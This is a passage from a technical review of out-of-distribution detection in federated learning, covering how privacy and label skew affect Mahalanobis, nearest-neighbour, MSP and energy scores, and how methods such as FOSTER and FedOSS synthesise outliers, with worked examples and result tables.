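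A standard repair is shrinkage, which Turazza and colleagues use when needed. It mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\widetilde{\Sigma} = (1-\rho)\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances and $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The new matrix has an inverse, but the distances can depend heavily on $\rho$. Suppose the estimated variance is 1 in 49 directions and 0 in the other 463. With $\rho = 0.1$, a deviation in one of the 463 directions counts about 95 times as much as an equal deviation in one of the 49, although the client has no data to justify the extra weight.

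Combining data solves this more directly. If eleven clients each hold 50 samples of the class, together they have 550, which can cover all 512 directions, although a reliable estimate would take many more. The clients can combine their data by sending sums and keeping the samples private.

### Nearest neighbours need individual features

The nearest-neighbour score can't be computed from means and covariances. In the example with features {1, 3, 7, 9}, if all four belong to one class, a new input at 5 is at the class mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but its nearest training feature is 2 away. The nearest-neighbour score reflects the gap between 3 and 7 only because it is computed from the individual features.

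A client that searches only its own features will misjudge other clients' classes. For the client with {1, 3}, an input at 8 is 5 away from the nearest feature, but the other client has features only 1 away. To get the exact score without sharing its stored features, a client could send the new input's features to all the others. Each would reply with its $k$ smallest distances, and the $k$-th smallest of all the replies is the score. But this would expose the new input and require the other clients to be online for every decision.

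*Federated Coreset Subsampling for Distributed Memory Banks* (Witzemann, Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) builds one shared bank instead. It adapts PatchCore, which detects defects in product photographs using a bank of features from small image patches of defect-free products. PatchCore keeps its bank small by repeatedly adding the feature farthest from everything already stored. In the federated version, each client proposes its own farthest feature and reports the distance, and the server adds the one with the largest distance. If the bank contains only 1, the client with {1, 3} proposes 3 and the client with {7, 9} proposes 9. The server picks 9, just as it would if it had all four features.

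The federated and centralised versions had the same AUROC for telling defective pixels from normal ones on each of the 15 product types tested, with an average of 95.9%. The method needs one round of communication for each stored feature, unless clients propose several at once. In a quicker variant, each client selects its features in advance and the server thins out the combined set. This variant averaged 95.8%, but scored 88.1% on screws, compared with 90.2% for the original method.

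Sharing a bank helped most when clients had little data. With one training image per client, image-level AUROC rose from 84.2% with separate banks to 89.2% with a shared one. With 64 images per client, it rose only from 97.1% to 97.4%. Witzemann and colleagues also simulated changes in lighting and cameras. Adding only other clients' features closed between half and three quarters of the image-level performance gap between an outdated bank and one built from all the client's new data. Those features improved defect localisation only if the client had no new images of its own.

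This method keeps the images private, but clients still send features of individual image patches. *FedDyMem* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has clients send averages of features instead, which the server merges by clustering. This exposes less detail but makes the distances approximate. If the two clients in the example sent only their averages, 2 and 8, an input at 5 would appear to be 3 from its nearest neighbour instead of 2. Both methods are for anomaly detection on a single kind of product or scan, so their results don't show how well a shared bank would work with many known classes and uneven clients.

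*DIsoN* (2025) compares a medical test image with remote training data without building a bank. One party holds all the training data and another holds the test image. Together they train a small classifier to tell the image apart from the training data, exchanging model updates instead of images. An image that is easy to separate is more likely to be OOD. The method needs a new round of training for every test image. It also assumes that a single party holds all the ID data, which isn't true of most federations.

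### Outliers may be missing everywhere

Outlier exposure is sometimes possible even when client data are private, because a server can send every client the same public photographs. Yu and colleagues argue that using such collections can be too demanding for clients with limited resources. *GAFD-CC* (2025) cites a 2025 attempt to use outlier exposure in federated learning and notes that the method depends on how representative the outliers are. Public photographs may not resemble an unknown lung disease, and pooling all the hospitals' scans wouldn't provide examples of a disease that none of them has seen.

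Privacy makes it harder to check the outliers against other clients' classes. In a centralised test, Du and colleagues removed any overlap between the outlier images and the known classes. In a federation, a shared list of class names would help with this check if the outliers have labels.

Synthetic outliers remove the need to collect real ones. In the same test, VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7% when locating objects in photographs, compared with 90.2% for outlier exposure with real images. But VOS used 1,000 known samples per class to estimate its Gaussians.

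### VOS with little local data

VOS draws its outliers from the edges of each class's Gaussian, so it needs a good estimate of how far the class extends. With too few samples, the estimated covariance may have no inverse, in which case outliers drawn from it would vary only in the directions in which the samples differed.

In Yu and colleagues' 2023 tests of FOSTER, VOS often did worse than simple post-hoc scores, which they attributed to the small amount of data on each client. Their CIFAR-100 results for different numbers of classes per client offer a way to check this explanation. The table's figures for images per class assume that the 100 clients share the 50,000 training images evenly, so that each has 500.

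| Classes per client | Images per class | Energy AUROC (%) | VOS AUROC (%) | MSP AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 50 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 86.1 |
| 5 | about 100 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 87.8 |
| 3 | about 167 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 86.8 |

All three settings have far fewer than 1,000 images per class, so a lack of data could explain why VOS does poorly overall. It doesn't explain the decline, because VOS gets worse as the number of images per class rises. The shared covariance doesn't explain the decline either, because with 500 images per client it can cover at most 490, 495 or 497 directions, nearly the same number in all three settings.

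VOS declines alongside energy, while MSP hardly changes. VOS always beats energy, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The original VOS detector scores inputs by their energy-based probability. If Yu and colleagues did the same, the virtual outliers helped and the energy score was the weakness. If they used MSP, training with virtual outliers made MSP worse, by 2.3 points with ten classes per client and 10.5 points with three.

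Yu and colleagues' paper says that FOSTER uses MSP but doesn't specify the score for VOS. Their published code offers both MSP and energy. Its example command for testing VOS selects MSP, but it is for STL10, a smaller image dataset, so it doesn't show which score produced the CIFAR-100 results.

Other results from the same paper give some support to the lack-of-data explanation. On STL10, 5,000 images are split among 50 clients, so each client has about 33 per class, and VOS scores 1.6 points below energy. On CIFAR-10, where each client has about 167 per class, VOS scores 1.6 points above energy. More data may therefore help VOS, but the two datasets differ in other ways. A better test would keep the number of classes per client fixed, vary the number of images, and report both MSP and energy for every model.

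### Which limits come from privacy itself?

When a client has few samples, it can't estimate its covariances reliably, and VOS lacks the data to find the edges of the client's classes. Enough local data would solve both problems even if clients shared no samples, and clients can reduce them by pooling sums. The FOSTER tests of VOS don't show how much pooling would help, because each client made its outliers from its own data alone.

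A client with only cats and dogs can't learn what trucks look like from its own data, however much it has. If other clients share sums computed over their features, the Mahalanobis score can still be computed exactly. The nearest-neighbour score requires clients to share individual features, answer a query for every input or accept an approximation, so privacy restricts it the most among these detectors. The main difficulty with outlier exposure is finding suitable outliers, which would also be hard if one organisation held all the data.

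Energy needs only the model, so neither privacy nor a lack of samples for estimating statistics directly explains its weak results in the FOSTER tests. It had a slightly higher average AUROC than MSP in the centralised CIFAR-10 tests by Du and colleagues, but was about 10 points worse in the federated CIFAR-10 tests, at 78.1% against 88.3%.

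## How does uneven data damage detection scores?

MSP and energy scores need no shared data, but uneven client data can still harm them by damaging the trained model they rely on. In 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of FedAvg with MSP fell from 85.4% when clients held similar data to 58.1%, not far above chance, when they held very different data.

A client with few classes can learn to predict those classes confidently for any input. Uneven data can also make local models diverge between averaging rounds, and the server may average weights that serve different functions in different clients' networks.

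### Large logits from few classes

Suppose a shared classifier covers cats, dogs, trucks and ships, and one client has mostly cats, a few dogs and no vehicles. After local training, a picture of a frog might get logits of 4 for cat, 0 for dog, and −2 each for truck and ship. Their exponentials are 54.6, 1, 0.14 and 0.14, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 54.6/55.9, or 0.98. That confidence can come entirely from how common cats are in this client's data, even if nothing in the picture looks like a cat.

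Part of each logit is a bias $b_c$, a constant that the final layer adds for class $c$ whatever the input. The gradient of the client's classification loss with respect to this bias is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_c} = \bar{p}_c - \pi_c$$

Here $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability that the model gives class $c$ over the client's training images, and $\pi_c$ is the share of those images in that class. Training lowers the bias for class $c$ whenever $\bar{p}_c$ exceeds $\pi_c$. If the client has no truck images, the truck share is zero but the average truck probability is always positive, so training keeps lowering the truck bias. The model applies the same biases to every picture, including the frog.

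Real clients can be this uneven. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) uses a collection of skin images in which one client has 94.1% of its 3,954 images in a single class and none in two of the other seven. A model that had learned only this client's class shares would give every image an MSP of 0.94, whether or not it showed a known condition. The paper tests a correction in which each client scales and shifts the logits to match its own label distribution. The correction may help with the client's usual patients, but it could push an unfamiliar image towards the common class.

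*Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024) found that local models often misclassified images of rare known classes too, giving common classes the highest logit. Its method penalises those logits during training, with a larger weight for more common classes. The method in *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) subtracts more from the logits of rare classes before computing the loss, so training has to raise them further. Both methods aim to classify images of known classes correctly, and neither trains the model to recognise unknown images.

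In *FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026), clients share predictions on a public set of unlabelled images instead of model weights. A client can answer "unknown" for an image, because a biased client could otherwise pass confident mistakes to the others. As in FedOS, an image that one client marks "unknown" may still belong to a class that others know well.

Averaging can cancel some of the bias. Suppose another client has mostly ships and gives the frog the logits −2, −2, 0 and 4. If both clients use the same feature extractor, averaging their final layers also averages their logits, which gives 1, −1, −1 and 1. The MSP drops from 0.98 to 0.44. The server never averages personalised heads, so they don't get this correction.

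### Local models that move apart

In practice, clients change the feature extractor as well as the final layer. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hussaini, Theiß and Stein, 2025) describes client drift, in which each local model moves towards the best solution for its own data, and the average of these solutions often differs from the best solution for all clients.

Suppose a model has one weight $w$, client A's loss is $w^2$, and client B's is $9(w-1)^2$. Client A's loss is lowest at 0, client B's at 1, and their average at 0.9. If each client trains to its own optimum in every round, the server averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5 each time, so more rounds don't bring the weight closer to 0.9.

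The problem disappears if each client takes only one small step per round, because the average of their steps is then a step down the average loss. But this requires much more communication. In an appendix to the FOOGD paper, Liao and colleagues give a standard bound on how far clients can drift:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k\,\lVert \theta - \theta_k \rVert^2\Big] \le 4\eta^2(E-1)^2V^2$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the clients' weights $\theta_k$ and their mean $\theta$, with each client weighted by its share $w_k$ of the data. On the right, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $E$ is the number of local steps between averages, and $V$ limits the size of the gradients. The bound is zero for one local step and about five times as large for ten steps as for five. It limits how far the clients' weights can move, but whether they move in different directions depends on the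 clients' data.

Drift can reduce the gap between the scores of known and unknown images. If the averaged model recognises trucks poorly, a truck may get a low MSP even though trucks are a known class, while a frog, which belongs to an unknown class, may still get a high MSP because of the clients' biases.

### Averaging weights that do different jobs

The units inside a neural network have no fixed order. Take a small network with two inputs and two hidden units that computes

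$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$$

In client A's copy, the first unit takes $x_1$ as input and the second takes $x_2$. Client B's copy swaps the two units, so both copies give the same output for any given input. If the server averages the copies, each unit receives half of $x_1$ and half of $x_2$. The output weights, 1 and −1 in one copy and −1 and 1 in the other, average to zero. The averaged network therefore outputs 0 for every input, although both clients' models worked before averaging.

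FedAvg's shared starting weights make a complete swap like this unlikely, but the same unit can still develop different functions at different clients during local training. Yang and colleagues designed FedPD in 2023 for one version of this problem. They argue that some weights in an open-set classifier mainly separate the known classes, while others mainly help reject unknown ones. If a weight serves the first function at one client and the second at another, averaging could damage both functions.

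### How FedPD separates and aligns weights

Each FedPD client trains with two losses, one for classifying known images and one for rejecting unknown ones. The second comes from PROSER, an existing method that blends examples of known classes to reserve space between them. The client then estimates how much each weight $h$ matters to each loss. It could set the weight to zero and measure how much the loss changes, but this would mean running the network again for every weight. FedPD approximates the change from the gradient:

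$$\big|\mathcal{L}(h=0) - \mathcal{L}(h)\big| \approx \left| h\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} \right|$$

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 gets an importance of 0.1. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 gets only 0.02, because removing such a small weight changes little.

The client marks the top half of the weights for each loss and sends both lists to the server with its model. Suppose a layer has 100 weights and 20 of them are on both lists. Then 30 weights matter only for known classes, 30 only for unknown classes, and 20 for both. The remaining 20 are on neither list, and FedPD's averaging formula has no term for them.

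Before averaging, the server reorders the clients' channels (the units of a convolutional layer) so that similar ones line up. It picks one client as the target and matches every other client to it using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little total change as possible. Here the change depends on how different the channels' weights are. The server works layer by layer, reordering each layer's outputs and then the next layer's inputs to match. In the two-unit example, it would swap client B's units, and the average would compute the right function.

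FedPD aligns the known-class, unknown-class and shared weights separately, then takes a plain average over clients and adds the three parts together. Yang and colleagues say that alignment only reorders the channels and leaves a model's predictions unchanged. That is true if the same reordering applies to the whole layer. If the three parts are reordered differently, weights that belonged to one channel can end up in different channels, and the predictions may change.

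The main experiment uses five collections of digit images, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, one per client. All clients train on the same six digits and must reject the other four, so the clients differ in feature shift, not label skew. The table gives averages over the five clients.

| Method | Accuracy on known digits (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PROSER with FedAvg | 88.6 | 76.2 |
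| PROSER with FedMA | 85.6 | 76.2 |
| FedPD without alignment | 87.8 | 77.0 |
| FedPD, aligning the two overlapping halves | 90.5 | 80.8 |
| FedPD | 91.0 | 81.4 |

FedPD improves AUROC by 5.2 percentage points over PROSER with FedAvg, but most of the gain disappears without alignment. Separating the shared weights adds only 0.6 points. FedMA, an earlier method that matches units across whole networks, doesn't improve AUROC. Alignment may work only after the weights have been separated, but FedMA's result could also reflect its matching procedure, which differs from the optimal transport used in FedPD. The FedPD paper's "no splitting" result has exactly the same figures as FedMA, so the experiments don't show what optimal transport would achieve on undivided networks.

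Yang and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 evenly among five clients. With four, six and eight known classes, FedPD beat PROSER with FedAvg by 2.5, 4.4 and 8.6 points of AUROC, and the best competing method by 1.2, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The clients' important weights were in different places despite the even split, so Yang and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to conflict between the two losses. Uneven data may make the mismatch worse, but their experiments don't measure by how much. They include no test with label skew and no centrally trained model for comparison.

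### Detection as label skew increases

The FOOGD experiments vary label skew. Liao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients. Every client took part in each round and made five passes over its data between model averages. They computed MSP for the methods below and averaged the results over three runs. The OOD images are cropped pictures of scenes from LSUN-C.

The table includes two centralised methods that Liao and colleagues combined with FedAvg. FedLN uses LogitNorm, which rescales the logits to a fixed length during training so that the model can't lower its loss by making them larger. FedATOL uses ATOL, which generates artificial outliers and trains the model to detect them. The table also includes FedRoD, which uses personal classifiers.

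| Method | AUROC, α = 0.1 (%) | AUROC, α = 0.5 (%) | AUROC, α = 5 (%) | FPR95, α = 0.1 (%) | FPR95, α = 0.5 (%) | FPR95, α = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.1 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 83.4 | 43.7 | 38.2 |
| FedLN | 84.1 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 56.1 | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| FedATOL | 86.2 | 93.5 | 95.3 | 49.5 | 27.9 | 19.7 |
| FedRoD | 81.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 48.0 | 37.0 | 36.1 |

All four methods detect out-of-distribution data worst when client data are most uneven. FedAvg's AUROC falls by 26 points as α drops from 0.5 to 0.1, which accounts for nearly all of its decline. Its classification accuracy falls from 86.6% to 68.0% over the same range.

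Changing α also changes the class mix of each client's test images, but this shouldn't affect the AUROC of a shared model much. Liao and colleagues weight each client's result by how much data it has, so the average covers roughly the same pairs of ID and OOD images however the ID images are divided among clients. FedAvg's drop therefore reflects a worse model. This reasoning doesn't apply to FedRoD, because each client tests a different model.

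FedLN's results fit the large-logit explanation. Limiting the logits' length raises AUROC by 26 points at α = 0.1, but only by 5.5 at α = 5. Accuracy also rises at α = 0.1, to 75.2%, so the AUROC gain may come partly from a better classifier. FedATOL shows that detection can improve while accuracy falls. At α = 0.1, its AUROC is 28 points higher than FedAvg's, but its accuracy is only 55.9%, well below FedAvg's.

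Much of the damage seems to come from the final layer. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), a review, describes earlier work that found the most bias in the classifier and improved accuracy by correcting that layer after training. Liao and colleagues' results also suggest this. On the unchanged FedAvg network, FOOGD's detector, which uses features instead of logits, lost 8.5 points of AUROC as α fell from 5 to 0.1, while MSP lost 27.

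The drop looks especially large because of the choice of OOD images. Liao and colleagues tested four other image collections at α = 0.1, and FedAvg did better on all of them, with AUROCs from 62.1% to 77.0%. Averaged over all five collections, AUROC is 67.9% for FedAvg, 77.5% for FedLN, 81.4% for FedATOL and 82.4% for FedRoD, which moves from third place to first. The paper gives no results for the other four collections at higher α, so how much skew lowers AUROC can be measured only on LSUN-C.

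The figures also lack an independent replication. *FedSDWC* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for FedAvg, FedLN and FedATOL at α = 0.1 that match them to the second decimal place on all five collections. Separate training runs would almost certainly have differed slightly.

Energy performed poorly in Yu and colleagues' tests, possibly because the classification loss stays the same when every logit for an image rises by the same amount. Training therefore doesn't directly control the overall level that energy measures. But uneven data doesn't consistently favour either energy or MSP. In the FOOGD experiments, Liao and colleagues compared the scores for FedRoD at α = 0.1, and energy had a higher AUROC than MSP (85.6% against 81.0%) but a worse FPR95 (61.9% against 48.0%).

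### More classes, a different pattern

Liao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, again with LSUN-C as the OOD data.

| Method | AUROC, α = 0.1 (%) | AUROC, α = 0.5 (%) | AUROC, α = 5 (%) | Accuracy, α = 0.1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 67.2 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| FedLN | 74.8 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 61.0 |
| FedATOL | 81.6 | 79.3 | 60.5 | 43.7 | 64.2 |
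| FedRoD | 73.0 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 61.3 |

As clients' data become more alike, FedAvg's AUROC barely changes and FedLN's has no clear trend. FedATOL's AUROC falls by 21 points, far more than the variation of under 2 points between runs, while its accuracy rises by 20 points. FedRoD's detection also gets slightly worse.

One reason for FedAvg's stability may be the number of classes each client holds. At α = 0.1, a client can expect to get at least half of an even share for about 27% of the classes, or roughly three classes on CIFAR-10 and 27 on CIFAR-100. A client with 27 classes still has to learn to tell many classes apart, and no single class necessarily dominates its logits. This would also explain why FedAvg at α = 0.1 detects better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-100 is harder to classify. MSP's AUROC also has less room to fall on CIFAR-100, since it is only about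 71% even with similar clients.

Neither point explains FedATOL's decline, and Liao and colleagues don't explain it either. They list a single setting for the distribution that generates FedATOL's outliers, so those outliers may have suited some models better than others. Outliers generated too close to the known classes, for instance, would train the model to be less confident about familiar images.

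A more accurate classifier isn't always better at detecting out-of-distribution data. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, FedRoD was almost twice as accurate as FedAvg (57.8% against 29.5%) but had a lower AUROC (73.8% against 80.2%).

In these results, severe label skew badly damaged MSP detection for FedAvg on a ten-class problem with one set of OOD images. With more classes the effect was small, and two of the four methods had better detection under skew. The results therefore don't support the claim that label skew always harms detection. Uneven data alone doesn't mean that a federation's detector will fail, and making the clients' data more similar might not fix a detector that does.

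### Does skew make models overconfident?

Research on calibration offers a more direct test of whether skew inflates confidence. A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence suggests, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

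$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert A_i - C_i \rvert$$

Group $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $N$ predictions, with accuracy $A_i$ and average confidence $C_i$. If a model makes every prediction with 90% confidence and gets 80% right, its ECE is 10%.

*Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning* (Chu, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared central training with federated training across 50 clients. On CIFAR-100, expected calibration error (ECE) was 5.8% with central training and 10.5% with FedAvg on unevenly divided data (α = 0.5), and the federated model was overconfident. That increase combines the effect of dividing the data with the effect of dividing it unevenly. The results on handwritten digits separate the two. ECE there was 0.74% with central training, 0.88% with evenly divided data and 1.89% at α = 0.5, so most of the increase on this task came from uneven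 data.

Methods that reduce drift didn't remove the problem. SCAFFOLD, which corrects local updates so that clients move in more similar directions, had slightly higher accuracy than FedAvg on CIFAR-100 but also a higher ECE (11.4%). On the digits, its ECE rose from 1.9% when data were evenly distributed across clients to 4.5% when they were uneven. ECE increased with skew for all five federated algorithms compared, although the increase for FedDyn was smaller than the variation between runs.

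Methods that improve calibration in centralised training can worsen it when client data are uneven. Label smoothing trains a model to leave a little probability for the other classes. On CIFAR-100, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.8% to 5.6% in centralised training, but raised it from 10.5% to 15.6% in federated training with uneven data. A penalty on the gap between average confidence and accuracy worked better, lowering the federated ECE to 7.7%.

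Chu and colleagues reduced ECE further, to 6.1%, with NUCFL, which applies this penalty more strongly to clients whose updates resemble the global one, on the assumption that these clients' data better represent the federation. Reversing the rule raised ECE to 13.9%. Temperature scaling, which chooses the softmax temperature on held-out data, reached 8.2%, but it needed five images from each client on the server, which a private federation wouldn't allow.

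*Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) develops corrections that run after training and tests them with label skew and with handwriting divided by writer. Its skew settings need care in comparisons because it treats a Dirichlet parameter of 1 as equivalent to IID sampling. With ten clients, that value would still give uneven class shares, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

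Overconfidence and poor detection are related, but one doesn't imply the other. ECE compares confidence with accuracy on known classes, while AUROC depends only on how often known images score above unknown ones. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives every known image an MSP of 0.8 and every unknown image 0.6. If skew raises these values to 0.95 and 0.9 without making the model more accurate, its calibration gets worse but its AUROC stays at 100%. Detection gets worse when skew causes more unknown images to score above known ones, which can happen when a model gives a client's most common class a high logit on every image.

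## Can clients synthesise the outliers they lack?

A client with only images of cats and dogs has no examples that would teach its model to be unsure about trucks or frogs. Outlier exposure needs outside images, and VOS needs more samples per class than many clients have. FOSTER and FedOSS make virtual outliers from information that clients can exchange without sharing images. FOSTER (2023) generates features of classes that other clients hold. FedOSS (2024) takes known samples that the clients' classifiers disagree about and pushes them across a class boundary.

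### Generating trucks from a final layer

FOSTER starts from the idea that client B's truck images would be good outliers for client A. Yu and colleagues first illustrated this with real images by training a model on five CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as outliers, and testing whether the model could reject pictures of textures. Its energy scores separated images of the known classes from textures more clearly than those of a normally trained model or one trained with VOS. In a federation, client B can't share its truck images, so FOSTER needs a substitute for them.

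The substitute comes from the classifier's final layer. Each client has a personalised head, but it also uploads its weights, and the server averages the uploads into a global head $H$ with an output for every class in the federation. The server then trains a generator $G_w$, a small network that takes a class label $y$ and random noise $\epsilon$ and returns a feature vector:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{y,\epsilon}\Big[\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(H(G_w(y,\epsilon)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

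Here $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, and every label is equally likely. Given the label "truck", the generator gets a low loss if $H$ classifies the feature vector it produces as a truck. The server updates the generator after every round and needs no images to do so.

In the FOSTER paper, the equation for this loss contains the outlier loss, but the caption of the overview figure gives cross-entropy. Only cross-entropy makes sense, because the outlier loss doesn't depend on the label and is lowest for features that the head can't classify. The example commands that Yu and colleagues published with their code don't show which loss they used, because the cross-entropy option also appears in the commands for VOS and plain FedAvg, which need no generator.

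A classifier's final layer shows which side of a boundary trucks are on, but not how far from it they lie or how much they vary. Suppose the features are two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the final layer uses $z_1$ as the cat logit and $z_2$ as the truck logit. If real trucks have features near (0, 2), the final layer gives them a truck probability of 0.88. The generator can lower its loss by producing (0, 6), with a probability of 0.998, or (−6, 6), with a probability even closer to 1, although real trucks may have no such features.

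Yu and colleagues expect the generated features to resemble real ones because the head was trained on real trucks. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of generated features and features from one client's own images. The two groups don't overlap, but the plot includes no real features from the missing classes. It therefore shows that the generated trucks differ from the client's own classes, but not that they resemble real trucks.

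### Filtering the features and training on them

Client A downloads the generator and produces feature vectors for every class it lacks. It can produce as many as it likes, so it avoids the shortage of samples that troubles VOS. For each missing class $c$ it computes a mean $\mu_c$, along with one covariance $\Sigma$ for all missing classes. It then keeps a vector $v$ only if its density lies between two limits:

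$$\varepsilon_0 < \mathcal{N}(v;\,\mu_c,\Sigma) < \varepsilon$$

In one dimension with a variance of 1, limits of 0.001 and 0.06 would keep vectors between about 1.9 and 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. FOSTER uses the upper limit because generators often produce many near-copies of one typical example, and vectors from the tail are more varied. The lower limit removes vectors that are little more than noise. VOS also samples from the tails of Gaussians, but it fits them to the client's own classes.

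The client trains its head $h_k$ and its copy of the feature extractor $f$ on its $n_k$ images and the set $V_k$ of kept vectors:

$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(h_k(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|V_k|}\sum_{v\in V_k}\ell_{\text{OE}}(v)$$

Yu and colleagues say that $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ follows outlier exposure. For a vector with $c$ logits $h_1(v), \dots, h_c(v)$, that loss is

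$$\ell_{\text{OE}}(v) = \log\sum_i e^{h_i(v)} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_i h_i(v)$$

The loss is 1.10 for three equal logits and 2.70 for the logits 4, 0 and 0, so training makes an outlier's logits more equal. The first term is the negative energy at $T = 1$. The formula in the FOSTER paper reverses the sign of this term and sums the logits instead of averaging them. Under that formula, raising three equal logits from 0 to 10 would lower the loss from −1.1 to −41.1. Training could keep lowering the loss without limit and never make the model less confident, so the formula is probably a misprint.

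Because the outliers are feature vectors, the feature extractor never processes them, and this loss directly trains only the client's head. Real outlier images would train the extractor as well.

Other federated methods use synthetic data for the opposite purpose, to teach clients to recognise classes missing from their own data. In *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2021), which Yu and colleagues cite for part of their generator's design, clients train on generated features with the usual classification loss, so client A would learn to label a generated truck as a truck. *Subgraph Federated Learning for Local Generalization* (2025) uses synthetic nodes in the same way for networks of linked items. A synthetic truck can therefore train client A to accept trucks or to reject them, depending on whose classes count as known.

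### How much FOSTER gained

Yu and colleagues compared FOSTER with MSP, ODIN, energy and VOS. All five methods used FedAvg with personalised heads, and FOSTER used MSP as its detection score. The table gives the AUROC of FOSTER and of the best of the other four methods on each dataset.

| Known images | Clients | Classes per client | Best other method (%) | FOSTER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 3 | 88.4 (ODIN) | 90.9 |
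| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10 | 86.6 (ODIN) | 89.5 |
| STL10 | 50 | 3 | 75.3 (energy) | 76.7 |
| DomainNet | 12 | 5 | 68.7 (MSP and ODIN) | 69.6 |

FOSTER was ahead on all four, and its classification accuracy was at least as high as that of ordinary training. DomainNet contains pictures in six styles, such as photographs and sketches, and each style went to two clients. The data therefore had feature shift as well as label skew, and FOSTER gained only 0.9 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that clients with different styles provide less consistent knowledge about a class. For example, a head averaged over photographs and sketches of trucks may describe neither well.

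The CIFAR-10 average covers six sets of OOD images.

| OOD images | ODIN AUROC (%) | FOSTER AUROC (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 3.4 |
| Textures | 81.2 | 84.6 | 3.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 89.8 | 92.5 | 2.8 |
| LSUN-C (cropped scenes) | 90.6 | 93.3 | 2.7 |
| LSUN-Resize (shrunken scenes) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 91.1 | 92.4 | 1.2 |

CIFAR-100 is the near-OOD data here, meaning unknown images that resemble the known ones. Yu and colleagues emphasise FOSTER's gain on CIFAR-100 and attribute it to virtual outliers that lie close to a client's own classes. But the gain on textures, which look nothing like animals or vehicles, is almost the same. CIFAR-100 also suits FOSTER unusually well. For example, it includes pickup trucks, and most clients have no trucks, so they train to reject generated ones.

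The tail filter was essential. Without it, FOSTER's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 86.5%, below the 88.3% of MSP on a model trained without outliers. Yu and colleagues explain that some randomly generated vectors overlap with the client's own classes, so training on them makes the model less confident on familiar images. This explanation fits the lower density limit, which removes stray vectors, but not the upper limit, which removes the most typical trucks, the ones least likely to resemble cats. The experiment only turned the whole filter on or off, so the separate effect of each limit is unknown.

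FOSTER's lead over other methods also varied with the training setup. Its AUROC stayed between 89.5% and 90.9% whether 20, 50 or all 100 clients took part in each round, but its lead over ODIN was 4.5, 0.7 and 2.5 points respectively. These leads show no clear trend, so a difference of two or three points could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

The CIFAR-100 results give little support for the idea that FOSTER benefits from uneven data. Its lead over ODIN shrank from 2.9 points with ten classes per client to 2.5 with five and 1.4 with three. However, the number of classes missing from each client rose only from 90 to 97, so the supply of outliers hardly changed.

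Yu and colleagues also tried to keep the outliers from becoming too easy. Some clients hold both trucks and cats, so the shared model separates the two more widely as training continues, and client A then learns little from a generated truck. To bring generated trucks closer to the other classes, they replaced the label "truck" with a mixture that gives 0.8 to trucks and a random value below 0.2 to each other class. On STL10 this raised AUROC from 76.7% to 78.7% but lowered accuracy on known images from 84.1% to 82.9%.

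### Pushing known samples across a boundary

FedOSS assumes that all clients have the same $K$ known diseases, so it doesn't need a class that only some of them have. Its main classifier has one output for each known disease and another for "unknown", so it can reject an image without a threshold. The server averages this classifier and the feature extractor across clients. Each client also trains a personalised classifier with only the $K$ known outputs. The server sends all of these personalised classifiers to every client without averaging them.

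A client then runs all $C$ personalised classifiers on each of its own labelled samples and computes the share that give the right label:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_j(x)=y\big]$$

If five of eight classifiers label a pneumonia scan correctly, $s$ is 0.625. Zhu and colleagues treat samples with $s = 1$ as close to the centre of their class, samples with $s = 0$ as hard cases outside it, and samples in between as boundary samples. The main classifiers wouldn't work for this step because averaging makes them so similar that they nearly always agree, so almost every score would be 0 or 1.

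Next, the client changes the boundary samples so that the model finds them harder to classify. Training normally moves the weights to lower the loss. FedOSS holds the model fixed and moves the sample to raise the loss:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \lambda\,\nabla_z\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(z_t, y)$$

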